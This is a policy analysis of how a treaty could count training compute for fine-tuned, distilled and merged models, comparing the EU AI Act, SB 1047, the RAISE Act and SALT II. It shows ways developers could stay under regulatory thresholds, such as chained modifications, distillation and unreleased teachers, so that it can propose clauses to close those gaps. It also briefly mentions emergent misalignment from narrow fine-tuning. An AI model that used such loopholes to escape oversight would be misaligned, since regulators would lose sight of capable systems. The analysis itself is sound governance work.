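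The modifier's duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. Once the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, the European Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. The modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

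The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original provider, because its later changes all count as part of the same model. If Meta trained Llama 3.1 further, using half as much compute as the original training, it would have to update its documentation and the model's compute total, but the result wouldn't count as a second model with separate duties.

It is less clear who has modified a model when a customer supplies the data and the developer fine-tunes it on its own servers. The Commission decides such cases individually and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. A treaty could also look at who controls the weights, since whoever holds them and runs the chips can report the compute.

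### Three modifications of 30 percent

Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights. Three unrelated companies then modify it in turn, each adding 30% to the total compute used to produce the model it received.

| Stage | Compute added | Share of the model received | Share of the first model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | | | | 8 × 10^24 |
| First modifier | 2.4 × 10^24 | 30% | 30% | 1.04 × 10^25 |
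| Second modifier | 3.12 × 10^24 | 30% | 39% | 1.35 × 10^25 |
| Third modifier | 4.06 × 10^24 | 30% | 51% | 1.76 × 10^25 |

The final model has taken 1.76 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The guidelines don't define "original model" for a chain of modifications, so it is unclear whether any of the three companies is a provider. If the term means the model each company received, none of them has passed one third. If it means the first model in the chain, only the second and third companies have passed one third.

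The first modifier is the hardest to cover, because it takes the total past 10^25 but adds only 30% on either reading. Article 51(2) of the Act presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities, but the resulting duties fall on a provider, and the modifier isn't one under the one-third rule. The original developer's model is still below the threshold, so nobody appears to have a duty to notify the Commission.

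The Commission could argue otherwise, because one third is only an indicator and taking a model across the systemic-risk threshold could itself count as a significant change in systemic risk. The EU's Court of Justice could also decide that the company meets the Act's own definition of a provider. The company could reply by citing the Commission's statement that modifiers become providers specifically when they use more than one third. A treaty that needs a definite answer should not copy this wording.

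An earlier version of the guidelines dealt with the problem directly. In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed two ways for a modifier to become the provider of a model with systemic risk:

1. The original model already has systemic risk, and the modifier adds more than one third of 10^25 FLOP.
2. The original doesn't have systemic risk, but its compute and the modifier's together exceed 10^25. The modifier must know the original figure, or be someone who could reasonably be expected to know it.

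The second test covers the first modifier in the chain, if that modifier could have known about the 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The AI Office included this test because nobody would have assessed the systemic risks of the original model, which was below the threshold. The Office also wanted the modifier to assess the whole model afresh. Section 3.2 of the final guidelines does not include this test.

The draft also used fixed amounts for ordinary models. A modifier would have become a provider after adding about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, one third of the 10^22 that the AI Office then proposed as the sign of a general-purpose model. A company could reach that by training an 8-billion-parameter model on 63 billion more tokens. The same amounts determined when an original provider's changes produced a distinct model. The final guidelines are far more lenient toward modifiers, and they drop this test for original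 providers.

Even the draft's wording left some doubt about the chain. It gave one third of 10^25 as "roughly" 3 × 10^24, and the second modifier's 3.12 × 10^24 is above that rounded figure but below the exact one. A treaty should state the exact number.

### American alternatives

California's legislature passed a fixed threshold in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. Fine-tuning below that threshold produced a "covered model derivative", and the bill required the original developer to take reasonable care that it did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

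This arrangement has an advantage over the EU's because some company would always have been responsible for a covered model, however many small modifications were made to it. But the bill apparently ignored fine-tuning of models that were not already covered. If one company had trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another had added 5 × 10^25, neither would have had any duties, even though the total of 1.4 × 10^26 would have been above the main threshold.

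In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced a worldwide licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced models, except those whose weights were public. The requirement applied from 10^26 training operations, including later training such as fine-tuning, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, adds that fine-tuning a covered model made abroad, or quantising it (storing its weights with less numerical precision), did not change its legal status.

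Under a rule like this, every modified version of a covered model stays covered, so nobody has to decide whether it is new. A treaty could apply the same principle to models above its ceiling. The American rule never came into use. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, days before exporters had to comply, that it would rescind the rule, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct.

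A drafter who wants to exempt small changes to public models could combine a percentage with a fixed amount, for example 10% of the original compute or 10^25 FLOP, whichever is higher. The fixed amount protects people who modify small models, and the percentage allows more training on very large ones. But in the chain above, each modifier could add as much as 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the first developer used for the whole model.

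### Where the 15 percent comes from

Pistillo and Villalobos wanted a percentage that would separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining in disguise. They looked for the smallest increase in compute that detectably improves a model's general abilities, and used the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. In their calculation, loss falls with compute as follows:

L = k × C^(−0.15)

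L is the loss, C is the training compute and k is a constant. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the standard deviation of the loss is about 1%. A fall of 2% is therefore unlikely to be chance. If the new loss is 98% of the old one:

(C_new / C_old)^(−0.15) = 0.98

C_new / C_old = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The developer needs 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15% to reduce false positives.

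The arithmetic is correct, but the exponent may be applied to the wrong quantity. The Chinchilla law divides loss into a floor of about 1.69, which no amount of training removes, and a remainder that shrinks as the model and its data grow. An exponent of about 0.15 describes the remainder. For the Chinchilla model, the law gives a remainder of about 0.25 and a total loss of about 1.94. Cutting the total by 2% would mean cutting the remainder by 16%, which would take about three times the compute. If the 2% refers to total loss, the same reasoning leads to a modification threshold near 200%.

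A detectable improvement also isn't necessarily dangerous. With a more precise test, researchers could detect a smaller fall in loss, and the threshold would drop even though the models were no more dangerous.

The scaling law describes how well a model predicts text after pre-training, but reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks. A developer could therefore use reinforcement learning to improve performance on those tasks without changing the model's pre-training loss, and a regulator that looked only for a 2% fall in that loss would find no new model. To justify a percentage for reinforcement learning, researchers would need to measure how performance on relevant tasks changes with reinforcement learning compute, and the results could differ between tasks such as mathematics and cyberattacks.

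The choice of percentage already matters for known models. Post-training took about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, or 25% of the compute used before it. If a separate company had done that work, it would have passed the 15% threshold but not the EU's one third. For OpenAI's o1, Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* cites an estimate that post-training may have taken 40% of all compute, or 67% of the compute used before it. At that level, a separate company would have passed both thresholds.

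### Percentages and fixed amounts

The table gives the compute that someone could add to three models before each rule applied. The last model is hypothetical.

| Rule | Model trained with 10^24 FLOP | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | Model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, one third | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, 15% | 1.5 × 10^23 | 5.7 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
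| SB 1047 | Model not covered | Model not covered | 3 × 10^25 |
| Higher of 10% and 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| MIRI draft, ban on post-training | 10^23 | 10^23 | 10^23 |

Under the EU rule, a modifier that reaches the specified amount becomes a provider. Under the 15% proposal, its added compute starts to count toward the main threshold, which for Pistillo and Villalobos was 10^26 FLOP. A student who added 20% to a small model would therefore be unaffected, because the total would still be far below 10^26. They estimate that training at that scale costs about $100 million, so adding 15% would cost about $15 million, which only large organisations could afford.

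A percentage threshold is most lenient for the largest models. Someone could add 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP to the last model in the table without becoming a provider, although that is more than four times the compute used to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B. A percentage threshold can also cover a weaker modified model while exempting a stronger one. A run of 4 × 10^23 FLOP is 40% of the compute behind the smallest model in the table, so a company that does it becomes an EU provider. The same run is only about 1% of the compute behind Llama 3.1 405B, so a company that modifies that model has no new duties, even though the result is probably much more capable.

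A fixed amount has the opposite weakness, because it is too loose for small models and too strict for large ones. At 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a modifier could use thirty times the smallest model's original training compute before reaching the threshold. At 10^23 FLOP, a modifier could add only 0.3% to the original training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which is less than Meta used for its own fine-tuning. The lower figure suits the MIRI draft's ban, but it would not suit a treaty that only required companies to document large changes.

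A fixed ceiling on total compute suits a limit on capability better than either kind of modification threshold, because it applies to the finished model however many companies worked on it. A percentage is more useful for deciding when the previous version's documentation and safety tests are out of date. The EU guidelines use one third for both purposes when the original model has systemic risk, and they leave a gap when it doesn't.

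### Adding a test of risk

Hacker, a law professor, and Holweg, a professor of operations management, object to relying on compute alone. A small amount of fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on narrow data starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Some changes, such as adding standing instructions or connecting the model to a collection of documents, involve no training. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a model on hate speech but uses too little compute to become a provider. Nobody then has to assess the resulting model under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

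They considered treating every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until tests showed that its risks hadn't changed. This would fit the AI Act's focus on risk, but many small companies couldn't carry out the tests. They instead propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong. The review is based on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for ranking possible failures by severity, likelihood and how easily someone would notice them. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the one-third threshold or if the review found major new risks. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually pass the review, while connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's files might not.

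Hacker and Holweg's article appeared in December 2025 but discusses the April draft, whose threshold they describe as a share of the original model's compute. The final guidelines also use such a share, so the criticism still applies. Hacker and Holweg also supported the draft's test of combined compute because it prevented companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by dividing development among themselves. The final guidelines include neither this test nor the one they wanted to add.

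Consequence scanning would be hard to use as the trigger for a treaty ban, because the modifier does the review and has a reason to find no major risk, and two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Scanning could work as an additional duty if the treaty listed the risks that a modifier must check and inspectors could repeat the tests. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping a copy of the base model so that testers can tell whether a fault came from the original or from the modification. Inspectors could use that copy too.

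### How SALT II defined a new missile

Arms control negotiators faced a similar problem with missiles. The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, allowed each side to test and deploy only one new type of intercontinental ballistic missile, which had to be light. Both countries were also modernising their existing missiles, so the treaty had to define when a modified missile became a new type.

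Under an agreed statement to Article IV(9), a missile is a new type if it differs from those that the parties had flight-tested by 1 May 1979 in at least one of these features: the number of stages, the type of propellant, the length, the largest diameter, the launch weight or the throw-weight. Throw-weight is roughly the weight of the warheads and related equipment that the missile can deliver. For length, diameter and the two weights, a common understanding between the parties set the margin at 5%.

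The fixed date prevents the problem with the EU rule. If a country lengthened a missile by 4% three times, each version would be within 5% of the previous one, but the third would be 12.5% longer than the 1979 missile and so would count as new.

The 5% margin still led to a dispute. The Soviet Union declared the SS-24 as its one new type and described the SS-25 as a modernised version of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The Reagan administration said that the SS-25's throw-weight was more than 5% above the SS-13's. It called the missile a probable violation in January 1984 and a violation the following year. Soviet officials replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight. The two sides had exchanged launcher counts but had not agreed on the weights of each missile, so they had no common baseline for the 5%. The United States also complained that Soviet encryption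 of test data made the missiles harder to measure. The Senate never approved the treaty, and the dispute was still unresolved when Reagan abandoned the treaty's limits in 1986.

An AI treaty that used a percentage would face the same problem, because developers' compute totals are often secret and even the EU accepts estimates that are 30% out. Suppose a company adds 30% to a model's compute. If the figure for the original is 30% too high, the modification appears to be 23%, and if it is 30% too low, the modification appears to be 43%. An error in someone else's estimate could therefore put the company on either side of a one-third threshold. When the two countries signed START I in 1991, they attached a memorandum with agreed technical data for each type of missile. An AI treaty could likewise record an agreed compute total for each major model when the treaty takes effect, and for later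 models when they are registered.

### A threshold with a fixed baseline

For a treaty that requires notification above 10^25 FLOP, a drafter could combine a total with a percentage:

*Whoever trains a model past the notification threshold becomes its developer, and the register records the model's total compute. Anyone who trains the model further adds their operations to the total and passes the new figure on with the weights. If the total exceeds the registered figure by more than one third, the person whose training caused this becomes the developer of the resulting model, and the register records its total.*

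In the chain of three, the first modifier raises the total to 1.04 × 10^25 and has to register. The next registration is due above 1.39 × 10^25. The second modifier raises the total to 1.35 × 10^25, just below that point, so it only passes on the figure. The third reaches 1.76 × 10^25 and has to register, although it too added only 30%.

The clause depends on the second company passing on an accurate figure. The third company could check it roughly against the size of the model and the amount of data, but an error of a few per cent could change the result. The treaty also has to specify who is responsible for the second company's model. Under SB 1047's approach, this would be the last registered developer, which is reasonable if that developer controls access to the weights. If the developer has published the weights, it can't supervise what others do with them, and the second company should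 at least have to test its own changes.

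## Decide how much of a teacher model's compute a distilled model carries

Both clauses proposed so far track a model's weights from one owner to the next, but distillation passes on abilities without the weights. A developer can train a student on the output of a teacher that took a thousand times as much compute to train, and neither clause would add the teacher's compute to the student's total. A treaty has to specify how much of that compute, if any, counts toward the student's total.

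### Learning from probabilities, text and corrections

A language model reads text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In ordinary pre-training, only the token that comes next in the text counts as right. If the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", training raises the probability of "Canberra" and treats "Sydney" and "banana" as equally wrong.

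When a developer distils on output probabilities, the teacher's probabilities replace that single right answer. The teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 3%, and training moves the student toward all three figures. The student's loss on each token is:

loss = −Σ p × log q

p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) note in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that researchers still disagree about why matching the teacher's probabilities helps. One explanation is that the probabilities of wrong answers carry information, for instance that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than banana.

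A developer can also have the teacher write answers and then fine-tune the student on them. The student learns less from each token this way because the text doesn't include the teacher's probabilities. But the developer doesn't need access to those probabilities, so the method works even when the teacher is available only through an online service.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token, so training corrects the student's own mistakes. Alibaba used this method in 2025 on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It took 1,800 GPU-hours and brought the model's score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest, to 74.4%. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6%.

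A treaty's definition of "distillation" should cover all three methods, because people use the word differently. Epoch AI uses it only for training on probabilities and treats generated text as synthetic data, while the current dispute between the United States and China is mostly about text.

### What distillation saves

Epoch AI divides the compute used to produce a distilled model into three parts: training the student, generating the student's training data with the teacher, and training the teacher. It finds that current policies typically count only the first. For the 8-billion-parameter student described earlier, the first two parts total 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, while pre-training the teacher, Llama 3.1 405B, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

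Claims about the savings from distillation often leave out the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute, but only because someone had already trained the teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues studied distillation with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, its data and its teacher. With enough data or compute, distillation never produced a lower loss than ordinary training. It was more efficient only when the student's training stayed below a limit that grows with the student's size and the teacher already existed or had other uses. For a developer that needs one student and has no teacher, training the student directly is more efficient.

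A company that tried to evade a threshold by training a large teacher only to produce a single small student would therefore usually waste compute. Distillation is worthwhile when a company makes several students from one teacher or uses a teacher that someone else trained, and these are also the most common commercial reasons for distilling.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. If two teachers predict text equally well, their students should turn out the same, even if one teacher took twice the compute to train. A better teacher can even produce a worse student if the student is too limited to imitate it. The teacher's compute is therefore a rough guide to what the student gains. However, these experiments measured how well models predict ordinary text, while much recent distillation is used to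 teach reasoning, where it may save more compute.

### DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, along with several smaller models distilled from it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, describes how DeepSeek trained the teacher, R1, by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek then fine-tuned existing open models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1.

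Assume that each sample averaged 8,000 tokens and that training went through them twice:

- Tokens: 800,000 × 8,000 × 2 = 1.28 × 10^10
- Compute: 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.28 × 10^10) ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP

Both assumptions could be wrong, but not by enough to change the legal result much. Three passes over samples of 5,300 tokens would give the same total. If every sample had been 32,768 tokens long, the limit DeepSeek set in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, two passes would have taken about 10^22 FLOP.

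The student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, that model scored 47.0%, which is 25.6 points below the student, or about eight of the contest's 30 problems. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) adds that the student beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematical reasoning. These results don't show that the student matched R1 on other kinds of tasks.

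R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and a regulator needs that figure to estimate the teacher's compute. *AraReasoner* (2025), an evaluation of reasoning models, reports that DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the total parameter count in the formula would make the estimate 18 times too high.

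| Compute behind the student | FLOP |
|---|---|
| R1 writing the samples, 2ND | 4.7 × 10^20 |
| Fine-tuning the student on them | 2.5 × 10^21 |
| Pre-training Qwen2.5 32B on 18 trillion tokens | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Training R1, including its reinforcement learning | 4.1 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek also threw away some of R1's answers. If it kept one in four, generating all the answers took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, which is still tiny. The fine-tuning took about 0.07% as much compute as the student's pre-training, far below the EU's one-third threshold and the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for fine-tuning.

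It is also only a quarter of the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft starts to monitor training. If the draft had been in force and Qwen2.5 had predated it, DeepSeek could have distilled R1 into the model without telling anyone. The cumulative clause proposed earlier would not have helped, since four such runs fit under the monitoring threshold.

### Four ways to count the teacher

A drafter could count only the compute the teacher uses to generate the student's training data, as the EU does when that data isn't public. A stricter rule would add the teacher's training compute to the student's total. The treaty could also cover every student of a covered teacher, whatever the student's total, or keep the usual count and lower the threshold tenfold for students.

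The table applies these rules to four models, using a notification threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Meta distilled Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model, from a larger one called Behemoth. By Meta's figures, Maverick uses 17 billion parameters per token and trained on about 22 trillion tokens. Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters per token and is assumed to have trained on 30 trillion tokens. In the last row, a school takes an 8-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens and fine-tunes it on 1,000 answers from Llama 3.1 405B.

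| Student | Without the teacher's training | Teacher's training | Count generated data | Add teacher's training | Cover students of covered teachers | Threshold of 10^24 for students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 32B Qwen student | 3.5 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^24 | No | No | No | Covered |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10^24, or 1.5 × 10^25 with all probabilities | 5.2 × 10^25 | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Covered |
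| 8B student of Llama 3.1 405B | 8.6 × 10^22 | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | Covered | Covered | No |
| School's homework helper | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | Covered | Covered | No |

The **generated data** rule counts how much the teacher wrote, which is a poor measure of how much the student learned. R1's samples added about 0.01% to the Qwen student's total compute. The addition can be much larger when the teacher supplies probabilities for a whole pre-training run or writes much of the training text. Epoch AI estimates that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of that model's pre-training compute budget, and calls this a relatively extreme case.

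Meta trained Behemoth and Maverick together, so most of the probabilities Maverick learned from came from calculations that Behemoth's own training needed anyway. If a regulator assigned all the compute for these probabilities to Maverick, it would add 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and take the model over the threshold, but assigning it to Behemoth would leave Maverick well below. A treaty that counts the compute used to generate training data therefore needs a rule for calculations that serve both models.

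Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training compute toward the distilled model's total. They illustrate the loophole of leaving it out with DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of less than $6 million excluded the R1 model that helped to train it. DeepSeek built the published R1 on V3's base model, so adding R1's whole total to V3's would count that base model's pre-training twice. A clause that includes teacher compute therefore has to count each shared ancestor's training only once.

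For DeepSeek's Qwen student, the EU's rule and the rule of Casper and colleagues give similar totals but count almost entirely different compute. The EU counts the pre-training of any weights a developer builds into a model but leaves out the distillation teacher, for a total of 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Casper and colleagues would count DeepSeek's own teacher but exempt the open Qwen model that DeepSeek downloaded from another company, for a total of 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

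Adding all of the teacher's training compute also means that the amount of distillation barely affects the student's count. The school's 1,000 answers would bring in as much of the teacher's compute as a trillion tokens would. Splitting that compute among the teacher's students would reduce this problem, but each student's share would then shrink as the developer made more students. A developer that distils another company's closed model usually can't find out how much compute went into training the teacher.

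**A rule could cover every student of a covered teacher**, which is one of two remedies Pistillo and Villalobos propose. The student's developer would have to know only whether the teacher is on a list, so the teacher's compute total could stay secret. The rule would also apply when the teacher is unreleased. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains an "incognito" model above the threshold, never sells it, and markets a student that falls below. Catching that student depends on whether regulators check models that companies keep for internal use. A treaty that applies to training rather than sales would cover the teacher from the start, provided inspectors know about the training run.

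Taken literally, though, the rule would cover the homework helper and thousands of models like it. It could also cover developers who never meant to distil anything, because web text now includes a good deal of AI output. The treaty would need to limit the rule to developers who used at least a minimum amount of teacher material and knew its source.

Pistillo and Villalobos's other proposed remedy is a threshold ten times lower for student models, which would reduce the EU's from 10^25 to 10^24. They base the factor of ten largely on how much smaller students are than their teachers. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, and Orca, a 13-billion-parameter student of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, took a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. From such cases they infer that developers can match a teacher with up to ten times less compute.

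But a smaller model takes less compute with or without a teacher, so the saving from distillation has to be measured between distilled and ordinary models that perform equally well. On that comparison, Pistillo and Villalobos's own chart shows the best distilled models needing 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Dividing the threshold by 2.5 would lower it to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and both DeepSeek's student and Maverick would still be under it. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite roughly tenfold savings from other kinds of model reuse, but those results come from reinforcement-learning agents rather than language models. Alibaba's on-policy distillation did save closer to tenfold, for a narrow set of reasoning skills, which is too far from 2.5 for a single multiple to fit both kinds of training.

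A lower threshold for distilled models also means that even a tiny amount of distillation can determine whether a model is covered. Without distillation, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model would be exempt at 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If its developer used a single answer from a teacher, the threshold would drop to 10^24 FLOP and the model would be covered.

### The clause New York repealed

New York's legislature passed a version of the rule on covered teachers in the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act. The act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The definition also included any model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the student's compute cost more than $5 million.

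The $5 million floor exempted large projects as well as small ones. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of 10^26 FLOP at about $100 million, so $5 million buys roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, DeepSeek's distillation run would have cost about $2,500, and a run the size of Maverick's about $2.2 million. Because the Act counted only the student's final training run, neither would have reached the floor, even with a teacher above 10^26 FLOP.

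The definition of distillation was narrow in other ways. It covered "any supervised learning technique" that used a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". This excluded a student as large as its teacher and a student that copied only one skill. A developer of on-policy distillation could have argued that its method was reinforcement learning. The clause also required the teacher to have exceeded the 10^26 threshold, so it did not cover a student of a student.

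The duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. A startup that distilled somebody else's model for $6 million would have had no duties, even though the result counted as a frontier model. The clause would mainly have applied to laboratories that distilled their own largest models.

Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and replaced it in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the new version removed the distillation clause and took its definition almost word for word from California. The amending bill, printed by the New York State Senate (2026), contains nothing about a teacher model. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

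According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected to broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", and the amendments addressed her objection by following California throughout the Act. The repeal should therefore not be read as a finding that distillation rules don't work.

### Distillation without the teacher's consent

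In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to extracting restricted capabilities in breach of the American companies' terms. They also say the Chinese government probably knew.

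The agencies also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the data DeepSeek took from American models. Casper and colleagues made a similar complaint about DeepSeek's own teacher model. Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile, because the agencies date DeepSeek's distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025 but list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers, and both came out later in 2025.

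China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September that the accusations were groundless and that distillation was a neutral technique used by companies everywhere, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry added that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. By mid-October, CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the US government had not put any company on its export blacklist over distillation.

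The two governments had already discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation itself isn't illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contract terms restrict the use of their output to build competing models, but treaty drafters can't assume that a Chinese court would treat a breach of those terms as theft.

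Sources also disagree about how much China has gained from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that better American safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay of GLM-5.5, Z.AI's next flagship. If so, distillation was probably saving Z.AI time. But this evidence is indirect and comes from one person, and Z.AI released another model, GLM-5.4, the same week.

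The disputed exchanges involve little compute by the standards of a treaty. The agencies speak of billions of tokens. If a teacher with 405 billion parameters generated 10 billion tokens for a foreign developer, that would take 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below even the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold. A rule that counted only generated data would therefore add very little compute for such an exchange. In a smaller project described by AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,750 examples derived from answers by OpenAI's o1. Even at 8,000 tokens an example, one training pass would take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

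### Who reports a student

Only the student's developer knows what went into the training data, so the main duty should fall on that developer. The teacher's developer can see who sends its service many requests but not how they use the answers, and if it has published the weights, it can see neither. That developer should still have to register the teacher and confirm on request that a given model is on the register. Neither duty requires it to reveal its compute total to a competitor.

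The treaty should apply whether or not the teacher's developer agreed, since consent makes no difference to what the student can do. But a Chinese company that declared an American teacher would be giving evidence to a government that has accused it of theft. The parties could agree to have the treaty's technical body keep declarations confidential, and not to use them in trade or intellectual-property cases. American companies might resist giving up such evidence, but without some such protection few developers would declare a foreign teacher, and inspectors would have to rely on technical signs of distillation. A state would also be responsible for a developer on its territory that hid its teacher, as the MIRI draft makes each party responsible for the companies it governs.

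A clause could combine a register of teachers with a floor:

*A developer must register a model as a student before training it on material that it knows a registered teacher produced, if the operations used to produce the material and to train the student on it exceed 10^21 in total. Material includes text, output probabilities and scores. Successive uses of such material for the same student count together. A registered student is itself a registered teacher.*

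If the register includes every model above 10^24 FLOP, the clause covers DeepSeek's Qwen student, Maverick and the 8-billion-parameter student of Llama 3.1 405B. It does not cover the school's helper, which took about 5 × 10^16 FLOP to fine-tune, or the Shanghai project. Registration would let inspectors ask for tests of a student whose abilities cannot be judged from its own compute, and it need not mean a ban.

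The figure of 10^21 FLOP separates these examples, but no experiment ties it to a level of ability. The 2025 reasoning model s1 is Qwen2.5 32B fine-tuned on 1,000 examples with reasoning written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 10^19 FLOP, and raised the score on AIME 2024 from 27% to 50%. A floor low enough to cover that run would also cover much ordinary fine-tuning.

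## Write rules for merged and enlarged models

The clauses proposed so far work best when each model has a single parent. A merged model has several parents, which often share an ancestor, so adding up their compute totals can count that ancestor's training twice. Merging also takes so little compute that a rule triggered by a training run may never apply to it. An enlarged model has one parent but may be several times the parent's size.

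### Averaging weights and adding changes

The simplest merge takes the average of each weight across k models:

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / k

θ stands for all the weights of a model. Averaging makes sense only if the same position in each network does roughly the same job, which is usually true when the models share an ancestor. Networks trained from different starting points can store the same skill in different places. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that line up the internal units of unrelated models before averaging them.

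A developer can also work with the changes that fine-tuning made. Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights gives a "task vector", and the developer can add several of these to the base:

θ = θ_base + λ × [(θ₁ − θ_base) + (θ₂ − θ_base)]

λ sets the strength of the changes. Subtracting a task vector can weaken a behaviour. Two refinements, TIES and DARE, discard some of the changes before merging. TIES keeps the largest changes and resolves cases where one model raised a weight and another lowered it, while DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest.

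Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested these four methods on 10,866 merged models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned nine specialists from each base model, in fields such as algebra, code and chemistry, and found that the merged model's average loss followed a simple curve:

loss = floor + A / (k + b)

A and b are fitted constants, and both A and the floor tend to shrink as the base model grows, so larger models were easier to merge. Most of the gain came from the first five or six specialists. The merged model's loss came close to that of one model fine-tuned on all nine fields, and the merging step took negligible GPU time. However, all the specialists shared a base model and training recipe, and a low loss doesn't guarantee that a model can complete tasks.

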